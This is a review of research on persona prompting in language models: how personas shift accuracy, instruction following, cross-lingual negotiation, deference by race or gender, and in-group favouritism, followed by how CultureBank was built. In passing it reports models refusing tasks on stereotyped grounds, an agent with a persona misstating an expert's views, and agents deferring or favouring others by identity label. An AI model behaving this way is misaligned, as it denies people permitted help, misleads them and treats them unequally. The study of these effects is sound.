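In the card game, the lowest scorer among the race and origin personas was "from America" for GPT-4o-mini, "from Africa" for DeepSeek and "White" for Qwen3. If all three models had absorbed the same stereotype from similar training text, their results should agree more than this. The scores may still support a narrower claim that a stereotype affected DeepSeek, which scored 77.0 as a White person and 45.0 as a person from Africa. A general effect of adding a persona prefix can't explain this 32-point gap, because the wording around the two personas is the same. If each score rests on 20 games, the gap is about three standard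 errors, but a gap that large is more likely to arise by chance when comparing the best and worst of six personas. DeepSeek also scored only 47.8 as an Asian person, which doesn't match the common stereotype of Asians as good at strategy and maths. Cao and colleagues have only the scores, whereas in *Bias Runs Deep* the model often gave the stereotype as its reason for refusing.

### Names, colours and experts

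In *Principled Personas*, Luz de Araujo, Röttger and colleagues (2025) tested personal details that have no bearing on ability. They told nine open models with 2 to 72 billion parameters that their name was, for example, Gustavo or Fatima, or that their favourite colour was green. They then asked the models 21,575 questions from 27 tasks on facts, logic and maths. Accuracy fell by almost 30 percentage points in the worst case.

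The measure was deliberately severe:

Robustness = min over p of (score with persona p − score with no persona)

where p runs over the 12 names or the six colours. Taking the minimum makes harm look more common than it is. If names had no effect and each difference had a chance error of two points, the worst of the 12 would still fall about three points below the baseline on average. Chance can't plausibly explain a fall of nearly 30 points, however, and a separate regression that didn't pick out the worst persona also found a significant loss from irrelevant details. The results contain another hint of a prefix effect, too. Depending on the model, in 3 to 14% of tasks even the worst name or colour did significantly better than no persona.

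Expert personas did better. Telling a model that it was an expert in the subject either helped or made no significant difference in 78 to 100% of tasks, depending on the model and the type of expert. More specialised personas helped slightly more, and each step, such as from maths to algebra or from algebra to group theory, added about 0.8 points. But when Gemma 2 27B played a very narrow expert, its accuracy fell in 22% of tasks and rose in half as many.

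Expert personas do worse when the task is mainly to recall facts. Hu, Rostami and Thomason found that even a minimal expert persona lowered accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, from 71.6% to 68.0%, and a long one lowered it to 66.3%. *When Does Persona Prompting Actually Help?* (2026) compared 38 expert roles on 1,140 open-ended questions and found only small overall differences. The roles did best in advisory fields such as medicine and psychology, while plain prompts were often better for explaining concepts.

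Luz de Araujo and colleagues tried three ways to keep irrelevant persona details from affecting a model's answers. The first told the model that attributes unrelated to the task should not affect its answer. The second had it answer without a persona and then revise the answer in character, and the third combined the two. These methods improved robustness only in the two largest models, Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen2.5 72B. In the smaller models they did not help and sometimes made the problem worse. Even where revision worked, starting from its ordinary answer made it harder for the model to play someone who should know less.

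### Personality in booking tasks

An agent with a persona can still complete its task. In *Persona-Guided LLM Agents for Task-Oriented Dialogue*, Shoaeinaeini, Harrison and Siddique (2026) simulated 9,000 conversations in which a customer books a hotel or restaurant. About 90% reached a natural end, and 85% produced a booking with the correct details.

However, the personality belonged to the customer, and the agent making the booking had none. The averages also hide large differences between traits. Bookings succeeded in 95% of conversations with unconscientious customers but only 76% with neurotic or disagreeable ones. Each trait had 900 conversations, so chance is an unlikely explanation. The study did not report booking success for customers without a personality, so 85% could be lower or higher than normal. A trait like disagreeableness is also relevant to the task.

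Simulated users can make a task harder by how they ask for it. In *PersonaCUABench* (2026), nine models attempted tasks on a computer. Average task completion was 0.689 with the original requests, 0.504 with requests from simulated expert users and 0.402 with requests from simulated senior users.

### Evidence from newer models

The tests on models closest to current ones use occupations rather than demographic groups. For *How Persona Conditioning Changes Open-Ended Task Execution*, Ji, Lee and colleagues (2026) took real requests in which users had assigned the model a role, and made a second version of each without the role. The two versions could differ by as little as the phrase "as a data scientist". Both contained the same checkable instructions, such as writing exactly eight sentences or ending with a set phrase. The table shows the change, in percentage points, when the role was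 present.

| Model | Following instructions exactly | Expert depth |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.4 | −20.1 | +7.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −17.0 | −0.2 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | −29.3 | +10.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | −30.1 | +1.0 |

A fixed program checked whether answers followed the instructions, so the losses don't depend on an LLM's judgment. They also persisted after adjustment for answer length. Compliance fell most for rules about an answer's content and less for rules about its outer structure. These losses are large for a few added words, and they come from roles that users chose because they expected them to help. Like the card game experiment, the study did not include a neutral phrase of the same length for comparison.

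A stronger coding agent showed no such loss. Kassis (2026), in *mimeo*, had Claude Sonnet 5 look for planted problems in engineering tasks with no persona, a one-line persona of a well-known expert, or a longer profile. It found 94 to 97% of the problems in every condition. A persona could hardly have improved scores this high, but a large loss would have been visible, so one is unlikely on these tasks. There were only four tasks, each run three times. The one-line persona did cause the agent to misstate the expert's views. On 20 questions about the more obscure ones, the agent with that persona attributed a wrong position to the expert one to three times, while the agent with no persona never did.

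## Does a persona work the same way in another language?

A persona may not have the same effect after a developer translates it for users in other countries. Eom and Khandwekar (2026), in *Cross-Lingual Persona Effects in LLM Negotiation*, had copies of one model haggle in English and in Korean. The copies reached a deal in 52.5% of the English negotiations and 77.3% of the Korean ones. A "headstrong" persona raised the share of deals in English and lowered it in Korean. With a second model, the difference between the languages was smaller, and the persona did not have opposite effects in the two languages.

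### Haggling in English and Korean

Gemini 3.6 Flash played both buyer and seller, as separate agents with separate instructions. The 12 scenarios came from CraigslistBargain, a collection of haggling tasks about items such as bikes, phones and housing. Gemini also translated them into Korean. Each agent knew the listing price and its private target. The seller opened at the listing price, and then the agents took turns. On each turn, an agent wrote a message and either made an offer, accepted or rejected. A negotiation ended when one side accepted or walked away, or after 16 turns.

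The experiment varied the language, the seller's urgency and the buyer's persona. Urgent sellers had one extra sentence in their instructions, "You need the cash quickly." The cooperative persona valued a quick deal that suited both sides and conceded readily. The headstrong persona held to its target price and conceded slowly, and only to avoid losing the deal. Neutral buyers had no persona text. Each combination ran three times per scenario, for a total of 432 negotiations. Two of the English ones failed for technical reasons. The table gives the percentage that ended in a deal.

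| Buyer's persona | English, no urgency | English, urgent seller | Korean, no urgency | Korean, urgent seller |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cooperative | 100 | 97.2 | 97.2 | 100 |
| Neutral | 11.1 | 38.9 | 50.0 | 97.2 |
| Headstrong | 13.9 | 54.2 | 27.8 | 91.7 |

Averaged over the two levels of urgency, cooperative buyers reached a deal 98.6% of the time in both languages. Neutral buyers reached one 25.0% of the time in English and 73.6% in Korean, and headstrong buyers 34.0% and 59.7%. The headstrong buyers' deal rate was 9 percentage points higher than the neutral buyers' in English but about 14 points lower in Korean. The difference between those two effects is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.039 after correction for four planned tests).

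In English, headstrong buyers surprisingly closed more deals than buyers with no persona (neutral buyers), perhaps because their instruction described losing the deal as something to avoid. One side walked away in 75% of neutral English negotiations, compared with 41% of headstrong ones. When the seller was not urgent, the side that left a neutral negotiation was usually the buyer, typically within eight turns, after treating its target price as a hard limit. In Korean, the walkout rate was only 25% with neutral buyers, and the headstrong instruction barely changed it (22%). Headstrong negotiations also ran out of turns in 25% of English cases and 18% of Korean ones, which almost never happened with neutral buyers in either language.

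I think these figures show that the persona did two things, but that in Korean there was little for one of them to change.

 The persona made the buyer slower to concede and less willing to leave, and English buyers had far more walkouts to prevent.

The language gap was therefore largest, at 48.6 points, for buyers with no persona. The cooperative persona added 74 points to the neutral rate in English and 25 in Korean. This may not mean the persona worked differently in Korean, because neutral buyers there were already at 73.6%, so no persona could have added more than 26.4 points.

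### Prices and concessions

To compare prices across a car and a phone, Eom and Khandwekar rescaled each agreed price p:

z(p) = (p − buyer's target) / (seller's target − buyer's target)

If a buyer hopes to pay $60 for a bike and the seller hopes for $100, a deal at $70 gives z = (70 − 60) / (100 − 60) = 0.25. z is always 0 at the buyer's target and 1 at the seller's. The average z was 0.513 in English and 0.263 in Korean, which would correspond to about $80.50 and $70.50 for the bike.

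These averages can mislead because they cover only completed deals. Suppose one bike seller will settle for $62 and another won't go below $75. A buyer who walks away from the second seller pays an average of $62, while a buyer who closes both deals pays an average of $68.50. The second buyer looks worse at haggling, although it got the same price from the first seller. Some averages in the experiment also rest on very few deals, such as four for English neutral buyers facing a seller with no urgency. Only two of the 12 scenarios produced a deal in every condition.

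Cooperative buyers largely avoid this problem, because nearly all of them reached a deal in both languages. They still paid less in Korean, at 0.70 against 0.94 when the seller was not urgent and 0.43 against 0.75 when the seller was. The agreement rate, 98.6% in both languages, does not show this difference in price.

The offers, which are available even for failed negotiations, show more precisely where the two languages differ. Buyers opened at almost the same price in both. In Korean, sellers then came down by an additional 0.349 of the distance between the two targets, or about $14 for the bike, while buyers came up by about $3.40 less. The two sides ended about $11 closer in Korean. The Korean negotiations were not noticeably longer, so the sellers did not simply have more time to concede.

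Politeness might have helped. An LLM judge found that sellers softened 11.7% of their refusals, counter-offers and similar moves in Korean, compared with 3.6% in English. The paper's abstract presents this as the reason for the result, but the body says the judge's labels can't establish a cause. No one systematically checked the judge against human readers, and even in Korean the sellers left most of these moves unsoftened.

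### What the design cannot separate

The persona and urgency instructions were in the same language as the conversation, so the Korean for "headstrong" may be a stronger or weaker instruction than the English. Neutral buyers and sellers with no urgency had no such instructions, yet their agreement rate still rose from 11.1% to 50.0%, so a difference in instruction strength can't explain that increase. Their listings and role descriptions were translated, though, and translation can alter the tone. Gemini added friendly closing lines, such as an invitation to message the seller, to four of the 12 Korean listings, and a Korean speaker on the team then removed them.

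The buyer and seller also always used the same language. Sellers made the larger concessions, but they may have been responding to how buyers wrote in Korean. Pairing a Korean-speaking buyer with an English-speaking seller, and the reverse, would help show which side's behaviour changed.

Eom and Khandwekar repeated the whole experiment with Qwen3.7 Flash. Agreement rose from 34.7% in English to 48.6% in Korean, but the 95% confidence interval for the increase runs from 0 to 28.7 points. Sellers again conceded more in Korean. The personas, however, had nearly the same effects in both languages. Headstrong buyers closed deals more often than neutral ones, by 11 points in English and 10 in Korean. For cooperative buyers, the differences were 26 and 28 points. The Qwen results therefore support the claim that language changes how often agents agree, but not the claim that it changes what a persona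 does.

### Other languages and other games

In *The Language of Bargaining*, Sinha, Kumar and colleagues (2026) kept the instructions in English while changing the language of the conversation, which removes most of the translation problem. They added a line telling agents to speak and bargain only in Hindi, Punjabi or Gujarati, and ran 4,320 games on four older models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Haiku.

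The effect of language depended on the game. In an ultimatum game, one agent proposes how to divide a pot, and the other accepts or leaves both with nothing. Responders accepted 93.1% of the time in English, 86.7% in Punjabi and 84.4% in Gujarati. They accepted 88.3% of the time in Hindi, but the difference from English could be due to chance. Opening offers were also lower in Punjabi, at 38 units compared with 43 in English. In a game where agents swapped resources, they traded about a sixth more in the three Indian languages than in English, but neither side's payoff changed reliably.

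In the game closest to the Korean experiment, a buyer and a seller haggled over a price. Nearly every game ended in a deal in all four languages, and the prices did not differ reliably. The agreement rates cover 350 of the 360 planned English games but only 308 of the Punjabi ones, so the Punjabi rate could be too high if the missing games broke down. The English agents' prompts also lacked the sentence about language that the other agents received, and, as with persona prefixes, that extra sentence itself may have had an effect. Writing it in the target language made little difference in the ultimatum game.

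*Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (Han, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence on whether a language affects all models the same way. Five models each played 2,000 ten-round prisoner's dilemmas against themselves, in five languages and with penalties multiplied by factors from 0.01 to 1,000. In this game, each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Language alone explained 1.5% of the variation in cooperation rates, while the particular combination of model and language explained 17.0%.

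The Arabic and Chinese prompts had a flaw, because they listed penalties but told the agent to maximise its reward. English and Vietnamese don't have that problem. Averaged over the ten penalty scales, cooperation changed as follows:

| Model | English | Vietnamese |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 41% | 24% |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 80% | 57% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 71% | 76% |
| Qwen3 235B | 46% | 47% |
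| Grok 4.20 | 74% | 84% |

Every agent in these games also had a one-line persona, either cooperative or selfish. Qwen3 cooperated in 7% of rounds with the cooperative persona and 80% with the selfish one. The game's story is a criminal interrogation, and Han and colleagues think the model may have interpreted "cooperative" as cooperating with the interrogator. Claude and Gemini followed the persona as intended at larger penalties but did the opposite when no penalty exceeded 1. These results show that a persona can have the opposite of its intended effect for reasons unrelated to culture. They pool the five languages, so they don't show whether translation altered the personas.

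*Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory* (Huynh, Dao-Sy and colleagues, 2025), an earlier study by an overlapping team, did separate personas by language. It used a game in which three agents each decide whether to pay into a shared pot. Selfish agents contributed almost nothing in either English or Vietnamese. With the cooperative persona, GPT-4o contributed much more often in English than in Vietnamese, while Mistral Large behaved about the same in both. The study had only six to ten runs per condition and used models that are now old.

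Huynh and colleagues attribute GPT-4o's behaviour partly to implicit cultural associations, but their data suggest that a model may also play a game differently in another language because it understands the game less well in that language. In a Vietnamese prisoner's dilemma with very small penalties, Claude 3.5 Haiku seemed to misread the numbers and try to maximise its penalties. Letting agents talk before they choose doesn't remove the differences between languages, since Buscemi, Proverbio and colleagues (2025), in *Strategic Communication and Language Bias in Multi-Agent LLM Coordination*, found that the effect of communication varied with the language, the personality and the game.

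### Changing the language or naming the culture

A developer who wants a Korean agent can have the model write in Korean, or tell it in English that it is Korean. Won and Hu compared these methods on 600 requests for advice about family, friends, partners and work. They tested 12 languages besides English and eight models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6. They also had the models choose between confronting the other person, withdrawing, and a less direct approach such as mediation or compromise.

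Models answering the original English questions chose confrontation 34.1% of the time. This fell to 28.8% when they worked in another language and to 32.3% when they played a native speaker in English, a drop about a third as large. Languages with more confrontation under one method often had more under the other. In open-ended answers, models playing native speakers used warmer and more sociable words but gave less help with planning what to say. The main differences remained after rewording the persona and leaving out the less faithful translations. The study had no advice from real speakers, so it can't show which method comes closer to what they would say.

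On questions about values, a persona can matter much more than the prompt's language. *Calibrated to Whom?* (2026) scored a system called JEV on a scale from 0 (its answers as an American) to 1 (its answers as a Saudi). Without a persona, it scored 0.08 in English and 0.06 in Arabic, so asking in Arabic did not make its answers any more Saudi. *Made-in China, Thinking in America* (2025) found that in other models, however, prompts in Chinese and a Chinese persona each moved survey answers towards those of Chinese participants.

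The two methods can also have opposing effects. In *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?* (2026), the prompts named the user's country, either in English or in the country's own language. Using the local language made Claude's answers more collectivist and Gemini's more individualist. *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (2026) compared such shifts with surveys of real people. Local languages made the models' answers vary more between societies, but this variation matched the real differences better in only two of four models.

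Language and cultural profile are therefore not interchangeable ways to assign a culture. Replacing one with the other changes the agent, and the size and sometimes the direction of the change depend on the model. Keeping the persona fixed and translating everything else is no safer without a test in each language. *Mitigating Cross-Lingual Cultural Inconsistencies in LLMs via Consensus-Driven Preference Optimisation* (2026) points out that such a test has to measure both whether the model's answers are consistent across languages and whether they follow the persona. A model that gives a Mexican user the typical American answer in every language is consistent but ignores the persona, while another might follow the persona only in Spanish.

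None of these results is evidence about the people who speak the languages. The "Korean" sellers who conceded so much were copies of Gemini, trading goods at American addresses for dollars. Eom and Khandwekar warn against using their experiment to stereotype human negotiators, and Sinha and colleagues say the same of theirs. Switching from English to Vietnamese made Claude Haiku 4.5 much less cooperative but Grok 4.20 more cooperative, so the two results can't both reflect how Vietnamese speakers behave.

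## How do agents treat one another when they know each other's identity?

The same argument can be more or less persuasive depending on the speaker's label. In *From Single to Societal*, Li, Liu and Feng had GPT-4o read arguments about contested claims, such as whether police officers should have to wear body cameras. GPT-4o changed its stance 66.4% of the time when the persuader was labelled White, and 76 to 79% of the time when the persuader was labelled Black, Hispanic or Asian. Agents also tended to yield more to agents that shared their label. Later experiments with made-up groups suggest that this favouritism depends heavily on whether the agent loses anything by it and on how the agent has seen its group behave.

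### Swapping the labels

Li and colleagues tested GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3, which their developers have all since replaced. The personas covered five genders (woman, man, trans woman, trans man and non-binary) and four races (White, Black, Asian and Hispanic). Li and colleagues also gave each agent with a persona an instruction, similar to one of the prompts in *Bias Runs Deep*, to mirror that persona's knowledge and abilities.

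The agents do two tasks. In the science task, two agents start with answers to the same graduate-level multiple-choice question, one right and one wrong. Each reads the other's reasoning and may then revise its answer. The 455 questions exclude any that all three models always got right or always got wrong. In the persuasion task, one agent argues against another's stance on one of 854 claims, none explicitly about gender or race.

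The researchers prepared the opening answers and arguments in advance and attributed the same text to "a woman" in one run and "a man" in another. They also swapped the starting positions, so each persona started with the right answer in half of the science trials and the wrong one in the other half.

To isolate the effect of one label, they paired an agent with persona p with an agent that had no persona, for a single round. Trustworthiness is how often the no-persona agent yields to the persona, and insistence is how often the persona refuses to yield:

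T(p) = (cases where the no-persona agent adopts p's position) / N

I(p) = 1 − (cases where p adopts the no-persona agent's position) / N

For example, the published percentages imply that Gemini adopted the man's science answer in 142 of 455 trials with one assignment of starting answers, and in 255 of 455 when those answers were swapped. The man's trustworthiness is therefore (142 + 255) / 910 = 43.6%. For the same answers, the woman's is (181 + 300) / 910 = 52.9%.

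The most and least trusted personas differed by 6.7 points, and the most and least insistent by 4.7. These figures are averages over models, tasks and both sets of personas. Chance inflates the gap between the highest and lowest personas, but in the persuasion task these gaps were statistically significant for every model. In the science task, most of the spread came from Gemini. The table shows how often each model yielded to a persuader of each race.

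| Persuader | GPT-4o | Gemini 1.5 Pro | DeepSeek-V3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No persona | 67.9% | 38.3% | 75.4% |
| White | 66.4% | 34.6% | 72.5% |
| Hispanic | 76.3% | 40.2% | 79.2% |
| Asian | 78.7% | 42.8% | 79.4% |
| Black | 77.5% | 47.5% | 82.1% |

Most of the gap between the White persuader and the others comes from extra deference to the Black, Asian and Hispanic personas, although Li and colleagues describe it as low trust in advantaged groups. GPT-4o yielded to a White persuader about as often as to one with no persona, and 8 to 11 points more often to the others. In the other two models, the White persuader did 3 to 4 points worse than one with no persona, and the others did 2 to 9 points better.

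### Do advantaged groups also insist less?

In the abstract, Li and colleagues write that personas from advantaged groups, such as men and White people, are less trusted and less insistent. The detailed scores support the claim about trust fairly well. Among the racial personas, the White persona was the least trusted for all three models in both tasks. Men were the least trusted gender in four of the six combinations of model and task, although DeepSeek trusted them most in the science task.

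The claim about insistence has much weaker support. In the persuasion task on Gemini, the White persona was the most insistent of the four races, at 69.1%, almost level with the Asian persona. On GPT-4o, it came between the Asian persona (30.2%) and the Black persona (37.0%). Women, not men, were the least insistent gender on both models. The science task fits the claim better. The White persona was the least insistent race on Gemini and DeepSeek, but the Black persona was the least insistent on GPT-4o.

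The yielding rates in the persuasion task also depend on an unusual instruction. Gemini and DeepSeek rarely changed their stance in the first round of a conversation, which left little to compare. For the one-round tests, Li and colleagues therefore told the listening agent to state its stance without justifying it, and this made the models much easier to sway. The 66.4% figure is therefore not a reliable estimate of how often GPT-4o would change its stance in an ordinary discussion. The instruction could also have widened the gaps between labels, because an agent that doesn't have to defend its view may rely more on who is speaking.

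### Longer conversations and larger groups

The gaps persisted in longer conversations, where the listening agents explained themselves. After five rounds on both GPT-4o and Gemini, Black agents persuaded White agents nearly 10 points more often than White agents persuaded Black agents. On DeepSeek, the difference grew from 20 points in the first round to 24 in the fifth. Adding more persuaders widened Gemini's gap from 10 points to 27.

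Labels can also change whether a group gets the right answer. In one version of the science task, half the agents were White and half were Black. Agents of one race started with the right answer, and agents of the other race all started with the same wrong one. If race had no effect, groups would be equally accurate whichever race started out right. The table gives the percentage of correct answers among groups that reached a consensus within five rounds.

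| Model | Who starts with the right answer | 2 agents | 4 agents | 6 agents |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | White agents | 57.7 | 56.7 | 58.6 |
| GPT-4o | Black agents | 66.7 | 68.3 | 67.9 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | White agents | 50.5 | 68.4 | 71.3 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Black agents | 67.3 | 58.5 | 58.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | White agents | 61.1 | 62.5 | 67.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Black agents | 76.1 | 74.2 | 73.7 |

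With GPT-4o and DeepSeek, groups of every size did better when the Black agents started with the right answer. The GPT-4o results for two-agent groups are less certain than the rest because only 55 to 61% of those pairs reached a consensus.

Gemini's result reverses as the group grows. With two agents, accuracy was 17 points higher when the Black agent was initially correct, but with six, it was 13 points higher when the White agents were. Li and colleagues conclude that the biases persist across group sizes, but the direction of Gemini's bias changed. Flint and colleagues (2026) also found, in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, that interaction can magnify a model's individual biases, create new ones or overturn existing ones, depending on the number of agents. A developer who tests for bias with pairs of agents therefore can't assume that a team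 of six will behave the same way.

### Agents with the same label

When both agents have a persona, the conformity rate C(p₁ → p₂) is the share of cases in which an agent with persona p₁ switches to the position of an agent with persona p₂. In-group favouritism would raise this rate when p₁ and p₂ are the same. The table compares the average rate over all pairs with the average over same-persona pairs.

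| Task and model | Gender: all pairs | Gender: same label | Race: all pairs | Race: same label |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Science, GPT-4o | 85.9 | 86.3 | 84.6 | 86.5 |
| Science, Gemini | 56.3 | 56.5 | 60.5 | 58.0 |
| Science, DeepSeek | 54.7 | 56.9 | 56.9 | 62.6 |
| Persuasion, GPT-4o | 68.1 | 71.8 | 64.0 | 69.8 |
| Persuasion, Gemini | 43.5 | 48.8 | 33.7 | 46.0 |
| Persuasion, DeepSeek | 72.3 | 79.8 | 75.9 | 79.2 |

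Agents with the same label agreed more than the average over all pairs in 11 of the 12 comparisons. The exception was race on Gemini in the science task, where they agreed less (58.0% against 60.5%). Two of the other science gaps are below half a percentage point and mean very little. The persuasion gaps are larger and consistent. Differences in how trustworthy or insistent the personas are can't easily explain these gaps, because each persona speaks and listens equally often in both averages. The averages over all pairs also include the same-label pairs, which makes the gaps look smaller. For race on Gemini in the persuasion task, removing those pairs lowers the average to about 29.6%, compared with 46.0% for agents of the same race.

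*Truth or Tribe* (Lei, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found a similar effect with fuller personas. An agent answered a question alone, then saw the answers of two other agents, one with a persona similar to its own and one with a very different persona. GPT-4o showed the effect clearly on MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions. When the two peers differed most in their similarity to the agent, its accuracy was 52.8% if both peers were wrong, 58.0% if only the dissimilar peer was right, and 87.0% if only the similar peer was right.

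Some of this bias could be reasonable. In the sample prompt, the agent is a software engineer, the similar peer is a data scientist who values analytical thinking, and the dissimilar peer is an artist who prefers intuition. On a technical question, the data scientist may well be more reliable. The researchers used many personas, so expertise probably doesn't account for the whole effect, but they did not separate expertise from similarity. Telling agents to judge answers only by their correctness, regardless of who gave them, reduced the bias more than either of two longer procedures that made agents reason through several perspectives.

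### Groups with no meaning

Social psychologists avoid the problem of expertise by sorting people into groups on trivial grounds. In the minimal-group experiments that Henri Tajfel and colleagues published in 1971, people grouped by their taste in abstract painters still favoured their own group when handing out rewards. Researchers have since tried the same approach with language models.

Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani (2026), in *LLMs Trust Their Own*, put 12 open models in a group called Blue and showed them seven peers who all gave the same wrong answer. Without group labels, the models adopted the wrong answer 13.3% of the time. This rose to 16.4% when the peers were also Blue and fell to 4.2% when they were Green. In a comparable human experiment from 1990, the figures were 32%, 58% and 8%, so the models showed the same pattern but yielded less to their own group. Distrust of the Green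 group improved the models' accuracy here only because the majority was always wrong, and it could have lowered accuracy if the Green peers had been right.

A dissenter helps people resist a wrong majority, but models followed their own group's wrong majority more often when one peer from the other group gave the correct answer (21.4%) than when there was no dissenter (16.7%). These rates are averaged over groupings by colour, by model family, and into humans and AIs. Asking the models to reason before answering removed most of these effects, and the Blue and Green majorities then misled them 8.0% and 4.8% of the time.

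Small preferences can also accumulate. Lee (2026), in *Human-like in-group bias in instruction-tuned language model agents*, ran simulations in which 20 agents, split into groups called Kappa and Tilon, interacted for 500 turns. On each turn, one agent chose how to treat another, for example by complimenting, cooperating with or criticising it, and fixed rules converted these actions into trust scores between 0 and 1. With all six models tested, which had 7 to 12 billion parameters, agents ended up with higher trust scores for their own group than for the other, by 0.014 to 0.100. This bias rarely took the form of hostility. Agents complimented or cooperated with their own group more and treated the other group neutrally, so counting criticisms would not have revealed any bias. The size of the trust gaps partly reflects the simulation's rules, because agents could see their trust scores and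 act on them.

The bias vanished when Lee hid the labels. This was a useful check on the simulation, but it reveals little about the models, since an agent can't favour a randomly assigned group that it can't identify. False labels are more informative. *Prompted Identity Degrades Cooperation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) grouped agents by model family, which other agents might recognise from their writing style. By mislabelling some agents, the study traced the effect on cooperation to the identity shown in the prompt.

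### Stakes, observed norms and reputation

Chen (2026), in *Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group*, tested whether meaningless group labels still lead agents to favour their own group when doing so means giving up points. Agents divided ten points between a member of their own group and a member of another. In one version, which earlier minimal-group studies of language models had used, the agent received nothing either way. In the other, it could keep points for itself.

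Twelve of the 15 OpenAI models showed a large label effect in the free version, giving their own group a median of about 6 more points than when the labels were hidden. In the costly version, the median fell to about 2, partly because an agent that keeps points has fewer to distribute. In one variant of the prompt, the agent kept about four points and the label effect was 2.6. If it had no preference without the label, its own group still received about 72% of the remaining six points, compared with 80% for a 6-point gap in the free version. The preference may therefore have weakened much less than the raw points suggest.

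Chen also found that after ten rounds of dividing points, in which each agent saw only the divisions that involved it, most models favoured their own group much more strongly, including strangers with its label. To find out why, Chen replaced the real history with scripted ones. In one, each group favoured itself. In another, the agent's own group favoured the other side. In a third, each group favoured itself, but the particular member of the agent's group had been stingy to the agent and the particular outsider had been generous. The table shows how many more points the agent's own group received than the other group, so a negative number means the outsider received more. The last three columns use the costly version.

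| Model | Label effect, free | Label effect, costly | Group favoured itself | Group favoured the other side | Stingy member, generous outsider |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 6.2 | 1.8 | 6.0 | −5.0 | 4.3 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 9.6 | 2.3 | 9.0 | −9.0 | −8.9 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.0 | 0.0 | 5.6 | −6.7 | −7.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.0 | 0.4 | 5.7 | −5.9 | −4.8 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.0 | −0.1 | 0.8 | −3.2 | −4.0 |

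All 18 models gave more to the outsider after watching their own group do so. Neither the number of points available nor a fixed loyalty to the group label can explain this change of direction. Chen concludes that agents mostly copy the behaviour they have observed. GPT-6 Astra, for example, almost always divided points equally when agents created their own history, so equal division was the only norm it saw, but it favoured its own group after a scripted history of favouritism. Opus 5.5 copied generosity towards outsiders more readily than favouritism towards its own group.

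An individual's record could override the group norm. Eleven of the 15 OpenAI models preferred a generous outsider to a stingy member of their own group, while the four smallest preferred the stingy member. When an agent saw a member of its group caught cheating, it stopped giving points to the cheater but treated the rest of the group much as before.

These results are less reliable for the smaller models. Rewriting the task in plain prose eliminated the 3.8-point effect of history on GPT-4.1 mini.

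### Where might the biases come from?

Models may have absorbed these habits from human writing. Savcisens (2025), in *Large language models act as if they are part of a group*, attributes "us versus them" bias to prejudice in the training data. Some experimental evidence supports this. Neuroscience News' *AI Mirrors Human Bias* reports that models complete "We are" more positively than "They are", and that filtering polarising text out of the fine-tuning data reduces the difference. Tech Policy Press' *New Research Finds Large Language Models Exhibit Social Identity Bias* reports that, in real conversations, models and their users were about equally positive about their own groups, though users were more negative about other groups.

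Agents could favour their own group because they absorbed the habit from human writing, but it is less clear that this explains why models defer more to Black than to White speakers. Li and colleagues point to growing public distrust of elites. Distrust of politicians or executives isn't the same as distrust of White people in general, though, and human writing also contains plenty of prejudice against minorities.

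Overcorrection in safety training fits that pattern better. If developers train a model not to dismiss disadvantaged groups, it may learn to give their arguments extra weight. That would explain why the Black, Asian and Hispanic personas gained relative to a speaker with no persona while the White one did not. Similarly, in an older experiment, *Can Large Language Model Agents Simulate Human Trust Behavior?* (2024), most models sent more money to women than to men in a trust game. But overcorrection doesn't explain why DeepSeek trusted men most in the science task, or why Gemini's racial gap reversed in larger groups. None of these studies compared the same model before and after safety training, which would test the explanation directly.

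Models may also be responding to what the label implies about the task. A prompt about body cameras that mentions the speaker's race for no apparent reason resembles a test of bias, and the model may give the answer such a test seems to call for. Models can be very sensitive to cues of this kind. In Chen's prompts, removing only the statement that the agent would receive nothing either way reduced the share of all-or-nothing splits from more than half to a quarter. Agents in Li and colleagues' persuasion task also had nothing to lose by yielding, so some of the measured deference might disappear if being wrong had consequences for them.

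Overcorrection seems the most plausible of these explanations for the racial gap in persuasion, and imitation of observed behaviour is the best-supported explanation for favouritism in groups with a shared history. It is unclear how well either explains the behaviour of current models outside these games. GPT-6 Astra, Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 barely responded to meaningless labels such as "Blue" and "Gold", but Chen did not test them with race or gender, which have far more associations in the training text.

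## What do CultureBank and similar tests measure?

An agent can play a Japanese buyer convincingly only if its model knows something about Japanese customs and uses that knowledge at the right moment. CultureBank, a collection of about 23,000 customs from around the world, is one way to test this. A high score means a model's advice matches machine-written summaries of social media comments. Many of those summaries are reasonable, but the comments often seem to come from visitors, and the human checks did not establish whether the customs are real.

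### From comments to customs

Shi, Li and colleagues (2024), in *CultureBank*, started from 34,000 TikTok posts tagged #cultureshock or #culturaldifference, with 720,000 comments in English from May 2019 to August 2023. They used a series of language models to turn groups of similar comments into "cultural descriptors", each recording one custom. Their running example starts with a comment about a traveller who left a tip in Japan, and the owner returned it. The table follows this comment through the process.

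| Step | What happens to the tipping comment | Result of the human check |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Relevance filter | A small classifier keeps it, because it concerns a custom | 79% of 100 comments sorted correctly |
| Extraction | Llama 2 70B records the group (Japan), actor (customers), recipient (service staff), behaviour (attempt to tip), goal (express gratitude) and agreement (0) | 82% accuracy across fields on 240 examples |
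| Clustering | The record joins similar ones about tipping in Japan | 93% match with one researcher's grouping |
| Summary | Mixtral 8x7B condenses the cluster into one record | 89.7% for fidelity, 96.6% for coherence |
| Agreement level | Software averages the agreement scores in the cluster | None reported |
| Moderation | Filters look for toxic or controversial content and personal data, and the record stays | 77% of 117 examples sorted correctly by the classifier for controversial content |

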